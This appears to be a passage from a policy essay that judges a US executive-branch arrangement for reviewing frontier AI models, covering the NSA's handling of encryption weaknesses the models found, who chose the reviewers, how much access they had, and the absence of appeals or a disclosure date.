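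The NSA also has an interest in codes it can break, and after Dual_EC, cryptographers have reason to worry about letting it see every new weakness first. Its conduct in December counts in its favour. It urged the whole country to replace the affected encryption, which an agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would hardly have done, and VandeHei reports that it issued the warning sooner than the companies had expected. But outsiders do not know what it did with the findings in the months before, or whether it held any back.

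### Judging the arrangement

Some of the five questions can be answered more firmly than others because the evidence is uneven. The order, the Fable 5 suspension, the blacked-out pages and the December statements are on record. Reports of the framework's contents, the pause and the rejected models rely on unnamed sources.

Trump announced the review in a public order, but what officials did with it was much less visible. Hickok pointed out that the order does not require them to report to Congress, even in an unclassified summary. Congress could have demanded a briefing, but it would have needed to know what to ask about.

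The government chose all the reviewers. The order lists about a dozen officials and agencies to consult, all in the executive branch. It does not provide for a panel of cleared outside experts, even one as imperfect as the five-person panel that examined SKIPJACK. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration was hard to trust with this job because it had gutted its agencies and was open to outside interests. The Brennan Center is a frequent critic of Trump, but the government could easily have answered this criticism by including outside reviewers. Participating companies also help select the trusted partners. A large lab could favour its own customers, and a small rival would not know why it had lost out.

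The reviewers had direct access to the models, which is better than a briefing. The access was short, came late and depended on the company's consent. Officials may also have asked about training data and internal tests, but companies could decide what to hand over.

Like an advisory body, the reviewers had no formal power to forbid anything, yet Anthropic switched off two products within days of a directive, and other companies accepted limits that no published rule required. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board also had more power than its title suggested. But unlike the inventors under that board, who could read the law that bound them, a small AI company cannot read the framework. The order also gives companies nowhere to appeal. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, which is easier for a company worth nearly $1 trillion than for a start-up.

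Outsiders have no set date on which they can check any of this. The benchmark could stay classified for ten years under the default rule, and by then the models it tested will be long obsolete. But the reason for hiding the encryption findings weakens as people replace the old methods, which federal agencies must finish doing by 2030, according to Otto. By then the labs and the NSA could publish what they found, when they found it and who had stopped work, and cryptographers could judge whether the months of silence had been useful.
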